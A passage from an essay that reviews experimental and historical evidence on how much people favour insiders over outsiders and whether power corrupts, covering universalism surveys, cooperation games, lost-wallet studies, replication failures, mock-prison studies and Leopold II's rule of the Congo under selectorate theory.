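If someone gives a friend $740 and a stranger $260, they might value the stranger about a third as much as the friend or nearly as much, depending on how the value of money changes as a person receives more of it. To interpret the answers, Cappelen and colleagues assume that this value is logarithmic, so each doubling of the gift is worth the same to the recipient. Going from $100 to $200 is then as good as going from $400 to $800.

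Let the insider's welfare have a weight of 1 and the stranger's a weight of *w*, and let *s* be the stranger's share of the money. The chooser wants to make this sum as large as possible:

ln(1 − *s*) + *w* ln(*s*)

Moving a little more money to the stranger adds value at the rate *w*/*s* and takes value from the insider at the rate 1/(1 − *s*). At the best split the two rates are equal, which gives

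*w* = *s* / (1 − *s*)

A share of 26 percent therefore implies a weight of 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35, and a share of 46 percent implies 0.46/0.54, or about 0.85. The table also shows the weights assuming that the value of an extra dollar falls faster, to a quarter rather than half when the gift doubles.

| Stranger's share | Weight if value is logarithmic | Weight if value falls faster |
|---|---|---|
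| 20% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 26% (China, India, Israel) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 37% (average respondent) | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 46% (Ethiopia) | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weights could also be much closer to 1. The calculation treats the gift as if it were all the money the recipients had. If each already had $20,000 and the chooser took this into account, an extra $1,000 would barely change the value of the next dollar. Someone who cared just 6 percent more about his friend would then give the friend everything, and a person who gave the stranger $260 would have to value the two almost equally. Respondents probably didn't think about anyone's savings, but the example shows how much the weights depend on what they had in mind.

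A national average may also differ from the outlook of a typical citizen. A country would average 26 percent if half its people split the money evenly and the other half gave strangers 2 percent. Outsiders would fare very differently depending on which half their ruler came from.

Still, the logarithmic weights give a rough idea of what parochialism might mean in practice. A ruler distributing a fortune who counted each outsider 0.35 as much as each insider would give each outsider about a third as much. This would be unfair, but if the fortune were large enough, the outsiders could live well. They would have more to fear if the ruler could benefit insiders by hurting outsiders. If he were consistent, he would impose a loss on each of two outsiders to give one insider a gain of the same size, because the two losses would count as only 0.70 to him. He would not do this to three outsiders,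 whose losses would count as 1.05. A ruler with a weight of 0.85 would not do it even to two.

### What imaginary gifts leave out

The respondents could not keep any of the money, so their answers show how they ranked other people, not what they would give up for them. A man who cared only about himself would have no reason to prefer either recipient, so he might well split the money evenly and count as a perfect universalist. A generous woman who gave most of it to her sister would get a low universalism score, even if she did far more for strangers than he did.

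The money was also imaginary, but in the United States, earlier research by Enke and colleagues found a strong correlation between answers to such questions and choices with real money. Universalists there also gave less to local charities and more to national and international ones. The only check across all 60 countries is a question about whether the respondent had helped a stranger in the past month. People who split the money evenly were 6 percentage points more likely to say yes than people who gave the stranger nothing. That difference is small, though a closer match would be surprising, since some people meet far more strangers in need than others do.

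In 11 percent of the decisions, people gave more to the stranger than to the insider. Cappelen and colleagues found that respondents who did this were less likely to have helped a stranger, and concluded that many of these answers had been recorded backwards. They reversed the answers of about 7 percent of respondents, and most of their results were similar without the correction. It is harder to correct for respondents' wish to look fair. An even split is the easiest answer to defend to an interviewer, so the true share of universalists could be below 26 percent.

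The survey could also understate people's compassion, because both recipients were equally well off. Someone who gives his neighbour $800 and a stranger $200 when neither needs the money might reverse the amounts if the stranger were starving.

### Cooperation across borders

Experiments on cooperation address some of these problems, because players help a partner at their own expense. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play a game in which two players start with 10 units each. Each unit is worth 2.5 minutes of the average local wage. Both players can keep their units or give some to the other, who receives double the amount given. Each person made 12 decisions, some with a compatriot as partner, some with a foreigner and some with a partner of unknown nationality.

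People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. On average, players gave away about 4.1 of their 10 units, and compatriots received only about 0.3 of a unit more than other recipients. Nations varied much less in this favouritism than in how much their people gave overall. Romano and colleagues found no links between favouritism and religion, the rule of law, family structure or the other national characteristics they examined.

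Most of these players were not playing for real money either. Only some participants in Brazil, India and Poland, randomly assigned, were paid according to their decisions. Payment made no significant difference to how much they gave or how strongly they favoured compatriots. That supports using imaginary money, at least for stakes worth less than half an hour's pay.

Players in this game expected compatriots to give more in return, and those who expected this more strongly also favoured compatriots more, so favouritism need not come from caring more about compatriots. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014), a meta-analysis of experiments with many kinds of groups, found that people treated insiders better than outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations overall. This means that a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more generous than one about an outsider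 roughly 59 times in 100. The difference was 0.42 in games where each player's result depended on the other player, but only 0.19 in one-sided games like the dictator game, which is evidence that expecting something in return matters.

This is mildly hopeful, because people who favour insiders in the hope of getting something back would lose that reason if they were powerful enough to need nothing from anyone. But they would also lose a reason to cooperate with outsiders, and some favouritism remained even in the dictator games. Someone who controls a budget also often faces a choice more like the one in the Global Universalism Survey, where whatever one person gets, the other loses. Favouritism was considerably stronger in that survey than in the cooperation game.

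*The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) tested whether people who favour compatriots are also more willing to rob foreigners, using a game played for real money in 51 countries. An attacker and a defender each had 10 units and decided how many to spend on the fight. Both lost whatever they spent, but an attacker who outspent the defender took everything the defender had kept. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people spent more on attacking compatriots than on attacking foreigners. They also spent more on defending themselves against compatriots. In Kenya, where the Luo and the Kikuyu have a history of violent conflict, players from these two groups did not fight each other harder than they fought their own group.

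Perhaps people see those close to them as their main rivals for scarce goods. In any case, favouring insiders when giving and competing fiercely with them seem to be separate tendencies. When 400 people in Britain played both this game and a trust game, their favouritism in one did not predict their behaviour in the other.

Romano, Gross and De Dreu also reanalysed the data from the 42 nations and found that 48 percent of players had given more to compatriots, 32 percent had given more to foreigners and strangers, and 20 percent had treated everyone alike. The 32 percent figure is weak evidence that a third of people prefer foreigners, because each player made only about four decisions about each kind of partner. An impartial person whose gifts varied a little would usually end up in one of the first two groups by chance.

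### Lost wallets

In a lost-wallet experiment that Alain Cohn and colleagues published in 2019, research assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at places such as hotels, museums and police stations in 355 cities across 40 countries, saying they had found them. Each wallet was transparent and contained business cards with the supposed owner's email address. The researchers varied whether it also held real money, and waited to see whether the person at the desk, who did not know about the study, would email the owner.

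According to Scientific American, the share of people who reported a lost wallet ranged from 14 percent in China to 76 percent in Switzerland. In 38 of the 40 countries, people were more likely to report a wallet with money in it than one without, the opposite of what would have happened if they had cared only about money. Cohn and colleagues tested explanations in the United States, Britain and Poland, and found that people felt more like thieves if they kept a wallet with money in it. People also cared about the owner, since they were more likely to report a wallet that held a key, which was worthless to anyone else.

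The researchers also checked whether people would report a wallet but keep the cash. *Would you return a lost wallet* (The New Daily, 2019) reports that nearly all the money came back with the wallets in both Switzerland and the Czech Republic, which has more corruption. It made no difference whether a camera, a guard or a colleague could have seen the research assistant hand the wallet over. Hardly anyone would have punished the people at the desk for doing nothing, so the result counts against Glaucon's claim that everyone will be unjust when it is safe.

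The differences between countries partly reflect the method. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, point out that ordinary people in China seldom use email. They handed in 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing, each with a code that let the recipient contact the owner through WeChat, a messaging app. The wallets contained no money, and 59 percent of recipients got in touch. In the original experiment, only 7 percent of people in China had reported a wallet without money. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because they also changed other parts of the experiment. Still, a low rate of emailing owners is weak evidence of indifference.

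A more serious limitation of the experiment as evidence about outsiders is that the names on the business cards were common in the country concerned, so the owner was a stranger but probably seemed to be a compatriot. For *Social Status, Empathy, and Religious Background*, Diekmann and Ries (2023) dropped wallets at tram stops in Leipzig and Zurich and varied the owner's name. In Leipzig they used German, Arab and Jewish names. They expected finders to discriminate against the minorities, but found no significant difference. In Zurich, finders returned 79 percent of the wallets belonging to "Urs Meyer" and 71 percent of those belonging to "Mahmut El Hakim".

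The Zurich difference was not significant either, but the experiment used only 223 wallets, so the true gap could be anything from zero to nearly 20 points. Finders may also have sympathised more readily with the Swiss owner. Among wallets with 108 francs in them, adding a key raised the return rate from 54 to 80 percent for Meyer but only from 62 to 65 percent for El Hakim. Each of these groups had fewer than 32 wallets, so the pattern might not replicate. At most, the study shows that many people in two European cities will go to some trouble for a man with a foreign name when they don't have to choose between him and one of their own.

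### Favouring insiders and harming outsiders

A person can care more about insiders without wishing outsiders harm. The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in 1999 that much discrimination comes from people reserving their trust and sympathy for their own group, rather than from hatred of others. Psychologists call the two motives "ingroup love" and "outgroup hate". They are hard to tell apart in a real conflict, because a soldier who fights for his country both helps his own side and hurts the other.

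Experimenters can separate the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm a rival group by offering a choice. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) describes a laboratory game in which the only way players could spend money to help their group also harmed a rival group. Contributions were about 30 percent. When players could instead help their group without affecting the rivals, contributions to the harmful option fell to about 6 percent. So most of those who harmed the rivals apparently did so only as a side effect of helping their own group.

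Those groups were artificial, and nobody had a reason to hate the other side. Weisel and Böhm therefore recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, including the bitter rivals Borussia Dortmund and Schalke, and offered them a similar choice about what to do with €40. They later paid six randomly drawn participants according to their choices. In another version, fans could help their own group alone or help the rivals as well. The researchers also ran the experiment with supporters of political parties.

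Overall, people were reluctant to harm the other side. Stronger enmity between the groups made them more likely to withhold help, but not more willing to do harm. But people were more willing to do active harm when the two groups disagreed about right and wrong, as opponents and supporters of legal abortion do.

That exception is worrying because it concerns the outsiders a sincere believer is most likely to persecute. Those who condemn a heretic see him as wicked, rather than merely different like a foreigner or a rival club's supporter, so the reluctance to do harm that protects most outsiders may not protect him.

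Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017), in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, and the 2014 meta-analysis both found that people were more strongly motivated to favour insiders than to harm outsiders. However, most experiments have no neutral party, which makes it hard to say whether a small gift to a rival reflects hostility or just the absence of favouritism. Abbink and Harris included neutral people in *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, an experiment with members of Thailand's opposed Red and Yellow political movements. Compared with what they gave neutral people, participants gave more to their own side and significantly less to their opponents. When Abbink and Harris divided people into artificial groups, they found favouritism but no discrimination against rivals.

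### Rivals and enemies

People can feel hostile toward rivals, not just indifferent. The psychologist Mina Cikara and colleagues put people into competing teams and had them read about good and bad events, unrelated to the competition, that had happened to members of each team. People felt less empathy for the other team's members, took some pleasure in their misfortunes and were annoyed by their successes. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of this research, notes the researchers' argument that the empathy gap comes more from this hostility than from special concern for one's own side. It adds that, in most research, concern for insiders seems to influence behaviour more than hostility to outsiders does.

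The two findings are compatible. Someone may enjoy reading that a rival has fallen in a puddle and still refuse to pay to have him pushed into one. A small cost and a little shame might be enough to stop him. For a person with great power, the cost could be close to zero, and flatterers might remove the shame. The gap in empathy persisted even when Cikara's team told some participants that their rivals had fallen behind or no longer posed any threat. If the same is true of real conflicts, a complete victory would not by itself make the winners feel for the losers.

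The most extreme attitude is to regard outsiders as less than fully human. Psychologists long looked for this attitude with indirect tests, because they assumed that people in modern societies would rarely admit to it. In *The Ascent of Man* (2015), Nour Kteily and colleagues asked about it directly. They showed people the familiar drawing of an ape developing by stages into an upright man, and asked them to place various groups along it. Many people placed some groups measurably below their own, as American participants did with Arabs and Muslims. Those who did so were more likely to support torture and violent retaliation, even after the researchers accounted for how much they disliked the group.

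People might use such a scale to insult a group without believing that its members are literally closer to apes, but their ratings still show what they are willing to tell a researcher about outsiders. Emile Bruneau and Kteily later put the same question to Israelis and Palestinians during the 2014 war in Gaza. The two sides gave each other similarly low ratings, although Israel was much stronger militarily. This suggests that a group's weakness is no evidence that it would treat its enemies more humanely if it were the stronger side.

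Most people also felt less compassion for outsiders they were in conflict with than for other outsiders. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* suggests that favouritism and hostility are more likely to occur together when groups compete for resources or political power. A struggle for great power would be such a competition, so the winners might take power when they felt least compassion for the losers.

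### Compassionate in what sense?

Typical people are compassionate toward outsiders in the sense that an outsider's welfare matters to them at least a little. In ordinary circumstances they will go to some trouble for a stranger, and most would rather not hurt people who have done nothing to them. It is much less reliably true that they care about enemies or moral opponents.

If compassion requires equal concern, the claim is false of most people, and even those who divided the $1,000 evenly may not want their rulers to be equally impartial. The Global Universalism Survey also asked whether the national government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than abroad. The average answer was between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" among both the most and the least universalist respondents. Universalists can give this answer without hypocrisy if, as the philosopher John Rawls argued,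 people who cooperate under fair institutions have obligations to one another that they do not have to foreigners. But a typical person who gained control of a government might take the same view of his duties, and then his private generosity to strangers would be a poor guide to how foreigners would fare.

The difference between doing harm and withholding help also matters more as power grows. The people in Weisel and Böhm's experiments mostly declined to hurt their rivals, but became less willing to help them as enmity increased. Outsiders who can feed themselves have little to fear from people who won't help them, but a ruler who controls their food supply can kill them by withholding it.

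## Does having power change how people treat others?

A ruler who starves his enemies may always have cared little about them, or ruling may have changed him. We cannot tell which from his record in office, so the best evidence comes from experiments that put some participants in charge at random. Some of these experiments give participants real control over another person's work or pay. In many others, participants only remember or imagine having power. This method is quicker and cheaper but has turned out to be much less reliable.

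### Supervisors and their workers

The psychologist David Kipnis published one of the first of these experiments, *Does Power Corrupt?*, in 1972. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that 28 business students supervised workers in a simulated company. Some students could raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer him, while the others could only use persuasion. Kipnis had fixed the workers' output in advance, so both groups saw the same work.

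Supervisors with formal powers used them often, relying on persuasion in only 16 percent of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also rated the workers lower than supervisors without powers did, even though the work was the same. Only 35 percent wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke afterwards, compared with 79 percent of the supervisors without powers. If each group had 14 people, those percentages represent five and eleven people, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

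The lower ratings may come from how supervisors explain effort. When a supervisor can only ask a worker to try harder and she does, he is likely to credit her own motivation, but if he has just offered her a raise, he will probably credit the money. Supervisors without formal powers were almost three times as likely to say that their workers were motivated from within. Among supervisors with those powers, the ones who tried most often to influence a worker had the lowest opinion of that worker. A ruler who forces everyone to obey might similarly conclude that his subjects are idle and do nothing without orders.

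However, offering a pay rise is hardly an abuse, and these supervisors became contemptuous and distant rather than cruel. MacLellan searched for a replication of the experiment and asked several experts, but found none. He then ran a pilot with seven students and reported that they almost never used their powers, but he counted only threats of punishment. All four students with formal powers had offered their workers a pay rise, which was one of the powers in the original experiment, so the pilot doesn't really contradict Kipnis.

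Authority can also make people more attentive. In a 2001 experiment by Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park, participants played either professors or students and exchanged emails about a meeting. Those playing professors later remembered more details of the exchange than those playing students, possibly because they felt responsible for how it went.

### Taking money from followers

The best experiments on whether power makes people selfish are in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), by Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues. The experiments used a version of the dictator game in which some leaders had more power than others. In the first, the researchers recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly chose 162 as leaders. The followers sat in the same room but had no say in the leaders' decisions, and nobody knew which followers belonged to which leader.

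A leader with one follower began with 220 points and the follower with 190. The leader could leave this unchanged, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, to take 150 points while followers lost 180 in total. Taking therefore always reduced the combined payout. The points were worth real money, and leaders earned about $16 on average for 15 minutes.

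The table shows the estimated share of leaders who took one of the selfish options.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break their own rules. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said which option a responsible leader should choose. Only about 3 percent named the selfish one, and the experimenters told everyone the result. Then 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, starting with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after another five they received the fourth, very selfish option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

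Most of the leaders had rejected the selfish option beforehand. In the last ten rounds, 53 percent of those whose power stayed the same chose it at least once, compared with 81 percent of those whose power grew. Acton would have called this corruption in the strict sense, because the leaders had stated their own standard and chance decided which of them got more power. Staying in charge did not have this effect by itself, since leaders whose power never grew were about as selfish at the end as at the beginning.

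It is less clear that power changed the leaders' feelings. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's choice with a formula, which in slightly different notation is

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c* · max(*x* − *n*, 0)

Here *U* is the leader's overall satisfaction, *L* is her starting money, *x* is how far she goes in taking from others, and *l* is what she gains with each step. The norm, *n*, is the most that other people would accept, and *c* is the discomfort she feels with each step beyond it. If *l* is greater than *c*, she takes as much as she can. Otherwise she stops at the norm. They theorize that power lowers *c*.

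Under this formula, a larger prize would never tempt someone who had been stopping at the norm, because her discomfort would grow in step with the prize. More selfish choices would therefore mean that *c* had fallen. But people may mind breaking a rule at all more than they mind how far they break it. Suppose breaking the rule feels as bad to a leader as losing 100 points. She will refuse to break it for 50 points but agree for 150, even though her conscience has not changed. In the second experiment, leaders' conduct did worsen much more when they received the lucrative fourth option than when they received extra followers.

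The effect of extra followers has a similar alternative explanation. Three followers shared a loss that would otherwise have fallen on one, so each lost only a third as much. A leader who wouldn't take 60 points from one person might take 20 from each of three.

The distinction matters more to psychologists than to people under a ruler's power. Great power usually brings larger rewards and spreads the harm over more victims, so if ordinary people act against their consciences under those conditions, they would often do so in office.

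The experimenters asked the leaders for their standards only at the start, so the leaders may also have revised them later. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an online collection of research, cites a 2012 experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, which found that people adjust their moral principles to fit their actions as much as the reverse. If rulers do the same, a corrupted ruler could sincerely believe he had always kept to his principles.

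### Remembering power

Most of the famous findings about power come from experiments that ask some participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Adam Galinsky and colleagues used this method in 2006 to test whether power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. After writing, 57 students drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly to themselves, which made it look backwards to anyone facing them, or to read correctly to others. A third of those who had remembered having power drew it to read correctly to themselves, compared with 12 percent of the others.

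In another experiment in the same paper, participants read about someone who, after a terrible meal at a restaurant recommended by a friend, wrote to the friend that it had been "marvelous". Participants then judged whether the friend, who didn't know about the meal, would take this as sarcasm. Those who had remembered having power were more likely to think he would, as though he knew what they knew.

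Neither result has held up well. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people in about 20 samples. In the original experiment, the difference between the groups was 0.77 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the high-power group would have scored higher than one from the low-power group about 71 times in 100. In the replication, the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to 51 times in 100. Only one sample showed a significant effect in the expected direction.

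Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and with online participants in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample showed a difference in the expected direction, and it was small. In the original experiment, the odds of drawing a self-facing E were about 3.6 times as high after people recalled having power. The combined replication results rule out an effect close to that size, but not a small one. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists only the Many Labs result for the 2006 paper and classifies it as a failed replication.

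These failures don't show that real power has no effect, since remembering power may be a poor substitute for having it. Mead and colleagues (2018) point out that remembering a powerful moment raised people's self-esteem in one experiment, but giving people actual power did not raise it in Kipnis's. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, note that participants in many power experiments can guess what the researcher expects. Someone who has just written about being in charge may therefore act powerful for a few minutes.

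Power posing had a similar history. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported an experiment with 42 people in which those who held expansive postures for two minutes differed afterwards from those who held hunched ones in their hormones, their willingness to gamble and how powerful they felt. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, expansive postures made participants feel somewhat more powerful but had no effect on hormones or gambling. Carney announced in 2016 that she no longer believed the effect was real. The original study did not measure how participants treated anyone, so the failed replication is weak evidence about whether power corrupts, but it is a good reason to distrust small experiments with striking results.

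Foulk and colleagues tried the method outside the laboratory. They followed 108 managers for ten working days and used exercises to make them feel powerful on half of those days. On those days, the managers reported treating their co-workers worse and being treated worse by them. Differences in character between managers cannot explain this, because the study compared each manager's reports across days. But the managers described their own conduct, and drawing their attention to power could have made them notice rudeness they would otherwise have overlooked.

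### Hypocrisy

In *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky reported that power makes people stricter with others and more lenient with themselves. They asked 61 Dutch students to remember having either high or low power. Half of the students then judged whether it was acceptable to inflate a claim for travel expenses. The other half rolled dice in private and reported the result, which determined how many lottery tickets they got. Compared with students who remembered having low power, those who remembered having high power condemned inflated claims somewhat more in the first task but reported higher rolls in the second.

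Of the five experiments in the paper, only the second gave people powerful or powerless roles. Forty-two students played prime ministers or civil servants, then rated on a nine-point scale how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Prime ministers rated their own speeding 7.6 and other people's 6.3, while civil servants rated the two almost the same. With about ten people in each group, the difference between the roles narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment also measured opinions about driving, not how prime ministers treated civil servants.

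In the last experiment, students who remembered having power they felt entitled to showed the same double standard, but those who remembered having power they didn't deserve judged themselves more harshly than they judged other people. If this is right, a ruler who believed that God or the people had chosen him could be more dangerous than one who knew he had no right to rule.

This paper calls for unusual caution because its second author, Diederik Stapel, was found in 2011 to have invented data. Willem Levelt, who chaired the main investigation, wrote that 55 of Stapel's 137 publications were fraudulent and that there was serious evidence of fraud in another 10. Scientific American reported that Stapel sometimes gave colleagues data that exactly suited their needs, claiming he had collected it earlier, so a co-author could publish false results without knowing it.

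None of this proves that anyone invented the hypocrisy data, and the journal appears not to have retracted the paper. The paper would be weak evidence even if every number were genuine. Four of its experiments relied on memories or word puzzles, and none had a neutral group. In two of them, students in the low-power group were harsher on themselves than on others, so part of the contrast may come from the effects of powerlessness. The statistics also contain errors. The main test for the fourth experiment implies 74 participants, although only 42 took part, which is probably a slip because other figures for the same experiment fit 42. The claim that power makes people hypocritical needs a large, independent replication before it deserves much weight.

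### Corrupts or reveals?

Many psychologists think that power mainly reveals character. On this view, people ordinarily hide or suppress some of their desires because others can punish them, and power lets them act on those desires. A selfish person becomes openly selfish, while a kind person may do more good.

The best-known evidence is from Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001). They distinguished people with a *communal* orientation, who help others according to need, from people with an *exchange* orientation, who expect something of equal value in return. They evoked power with small cues, such as a seat behind a professor's desk. When participants divided a set of tasks between themselves and an absent person, exchange-oriented people with power left more of the work to the other person, while communal people with power took on more themselves.

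Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) looked at *moral identity*, or how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. They had 102 students write about either a time they had power or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to 10 points from a pool of 500 that they shared with others. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but the pool could run out. Among the students who wrote about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one about 5.5.

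Both experiments relied on the kind of cue or recollection that has replicated poorly in other studies. They also looked for an effect that differs between types of people, which takes a much larger sample to establish than an average effect. So the evidence that power reveals character is no stronger than the evidence that it makes people worse at taking another's perspective.

Bendahan and colleagues used real power to test the idea that power only reveals character. Several weeks before the second experiment, participants completed a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start, but there was no sign that honesty protected them from becoming more selfish as their power grew. If power only revealed character, their behavior should have changed less than that of other leaders.

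In the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, power had more than twice as strong an effect on leaders with high testosterone, measured in saliva, as on those with low testosterone. In an experiment by Mead and colleagues, power made people feel more entitled and more willing to exploit others, mainly if they had high testosterone. In the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, Mead says that power has harmful effects when held by those who want it most. But testosterone is at best a rough indication of wanting power, and the low-testosterone leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment also became more selfish.

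How power changes people's behavior depends on their circumstances as well as their character. Chief Learning Officer's *Power Corrupts, Especially When It Lacks Status* describes an experiment by Nathanael Fast, Nir Halevy and Adam Galinsky. They randomly assigned students in a business exercise to roles that others either respected or looked down on, and gave them more or less power over a partner. The students then chose what the partner would have to do to qualify for a prize. Those with power but no respect chose the most demeaning tasks, such as barking like a dog. On this evidence, a despised official with a little authority may treat people worse than an admired official with more.

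Power may both change people and reveal what they were already like. It could make nearly everyone somewhat more selfish, and some people much more so. Which effect dominates affects how much choosing rulers carefully would help. If power only reveals character, a good enough test would keep most dangerous people out of office. If it also changes people, even candidates who pass the test sincerely may behave badly once in office.

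But if power reveals character, the Swiss experiment is not reassuring about typical people. Four out of five leaders with growing power took money in a way they had themselves called irresponsible. The leaders were business students, and other people might have behaved better. But they had not fought their way to the top, so a power-seeking personality cannot explain their behaviour.

### Two mock prisons

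The most famous experiment on power is one of the least informative. In August 1971 Philip Zimbardo turned a basement at Stanford University into a mock prison and randomly assigned young men to be guards or prisoners. According to MacLellan, guards made prisoners do push-ups, kept them from using the toilet and forced them to sleep on concrete. Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks, and for decades he presented it as proof that ordinary people with too much power can become tyrants.

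Even if the guards had acted entirely on their own initiative, nobody could say how much of their cruelty came from power, because there was no second group of guards with less power or different rules. The volunteers may also have been unusual. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* argues that such a small group of young men cannot represent the range of human personality, and that power doesn't corrupt everyone equally. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of a newspaper advertisement, one for a study of "prison life" and one that left those words out. The first attracted more aggressive, more authoritarian and less empathetic people.

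The guards in the Stanford prison experiment acted partly on the experimenters' instructions. For his 2019 article *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Thibault Le Texier went through the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 participants. He found that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners, and had taken many of the harsh rules from a mock prison students had organised a few months earlier. The guards did not realise they were experimental subjects themselves and thought their job was to help the researchers produce results about prisoners. On one recording, the student who played the warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher.

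The experiment may therefore be better evidence about obedience than about power. Some guards were harsh because people they respected had asked them to be, for a purpose they thought worthwhile. That possibility is also alarming, but it concerns loyal subordinates more than the person in charge.

The British psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a different kind of mock prison in 2001, which the BBC filmed and broadcast. They randomly divided 15 men into five guards and ten prisoners. The guards had better food and quarters and could punish the prisoners, but the researchers did not tell them how to behave. Most of the guards were uncomfortable with their authority and could not agree on how to use it. The prisoners grew more united, and on the sixth day they broke out and ended the guards' rule.

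Guards and prisoners then agreed to live together as equals. This arrangement soon faltered because some would not follow its rules and the others did not want to enforce them. A few men proposed to take over as new guards and run a much stricter regime, and support for authoritarian ideas had risen even among those who had favoured equality. The researchers stopped the study on the eighth day, two days early, because they feared what would follow.

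Reicher and Haslam concluded from their televised study that people don't slip into tyranny just because someone gives them a uniform. They argued that people are drawn to it when they identify with a group that stands for it, or when their own group has failed and a strong leader promises order. Zimbardo replied that a television programme was not a serious experiment. The men knew that millions of people would see them, which could easily have made the guards more timid, and there was only one group, with no comparison. But the study shows at least that randomly assigned power doesn't reliably produce cruelty, and that weak, doubtful guards can lose control to people who are neither weak nor doubtful.

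### From an hour to a lifetime

Almost all of these experiments gave people control over small tasks or small sums, usually for an hour or two. In the second Swiss experiment, a leader who took the ordinary selfish option cost a single follower about $1.20. The money came from the experimenter, the rules openly allowed the leader to take it, and the follower went home no poorer than he had arrived. Someone who would take $1.20 from a classmate under those conditions might be horrified at the thought of letting him starve, so results on this scale may exaggerate the danger of power.

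Laboratory results may also understate the danger. Nobody flattered the leaders or depended on them for a career. The leaders had no enemies to fear and no great cause that seemed to require harming anyone. A few minutes after the game ended, they were students again, among equals who could answer back. Years in power give a ruler time to get used to things that would have shocked him at first. Distance may make this easier. Leopold II of Belgium, for example, ruled the Congo without ever visiting it, so the game was fairly realistic in keeping the followers anonymous.

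Foulk's managers and the men in the BBC study had power for longer, but only for days, and an employer or a research team could overrule them at any time. No ethics committee would let a psychologist give someone unchecked power over other people's lives. We therefore don't know how large the effect is among people in office, and the 81 percent from the Swiss experiment is not a reliable forecast of how rulers would behave.

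A student loses nothing when his turn as leader ends, but a ruler who has robbed or killed people may face prison or death if he steps down. Each crime therefore gives the ruler another reason to hold on to power, by committing more crimes if necessary.

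## What have rulers with almost no checks done?

Leopold II was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium, as his personal property. In Belgium he had to work with a constitution, a parliament and ministers who needed votes, but in the Congo he needed almost nobody's consent. Because he ruled both at once, neither a difference in personality nor cruelty that grew over years in power can explain why he ruled them so differently.

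*Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) describes Leopold as an active and fairly progressive king of Belgium. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 Leopold backed a large road and railway building programme to relieve unemployment, and in 1889 he backed a law that banned children under twelve from working and limited older children to twelve hours a day. He also supported compulsory primary schooling and votes for all adult men. He resented the constitution and twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he could not govern without a cabinet.

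In the same years, his agents in the Congo were forcing people to gather rubber for him. His police, the Force Publique, earned low salaries plus commissions on what they delivered, and no law limited how they met their quotas. They beat, maimed and often killed people who brought in too little. They also earned rewards for killing rebels and proved each killing with a severed hand, which gave them a reason to cut off the hands of anyone they could catch. Bueno de Mesquita cites earlier writers who put the toll as high as ten million dead. But nobody had taken a census, and the best-known version of this figure is an estimate of how far the population fell, which includes the effects of hunger, disease and a lower birth rate.

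### How many people a ruler has to please

Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast with *selectorate theory*, which he and three colleagues developed. It assumes that every ruler wants most to stay in power and, once that is secure, to control as much of the country's money as he can. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler and some chance of sharing in the privileges he hands out. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. A dictatorship may have a huge selectorate, because where every adult can vote, any citizen has some chance of rising to influence, even if the elections are rigged (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues 2001).

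Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend. He can divide it among his essential supporters, or he can provide clean water, which would be worth $200 to each person in the country. If he depends on 1,000 supporters, each would get $100,000 in cash, and they will want the cash. If he depends on 5 million, each would get only $20, and they will want the water. The two are equally attractive when he has 500,000 supporters. In general, if he has revenue *R* and the public project is worth *v* to each person, a coalition of size *W* will prefer cash whenever

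*W* < *R* / *v*

The ruler's feelings about people who have no clean water don't enter into this at all.

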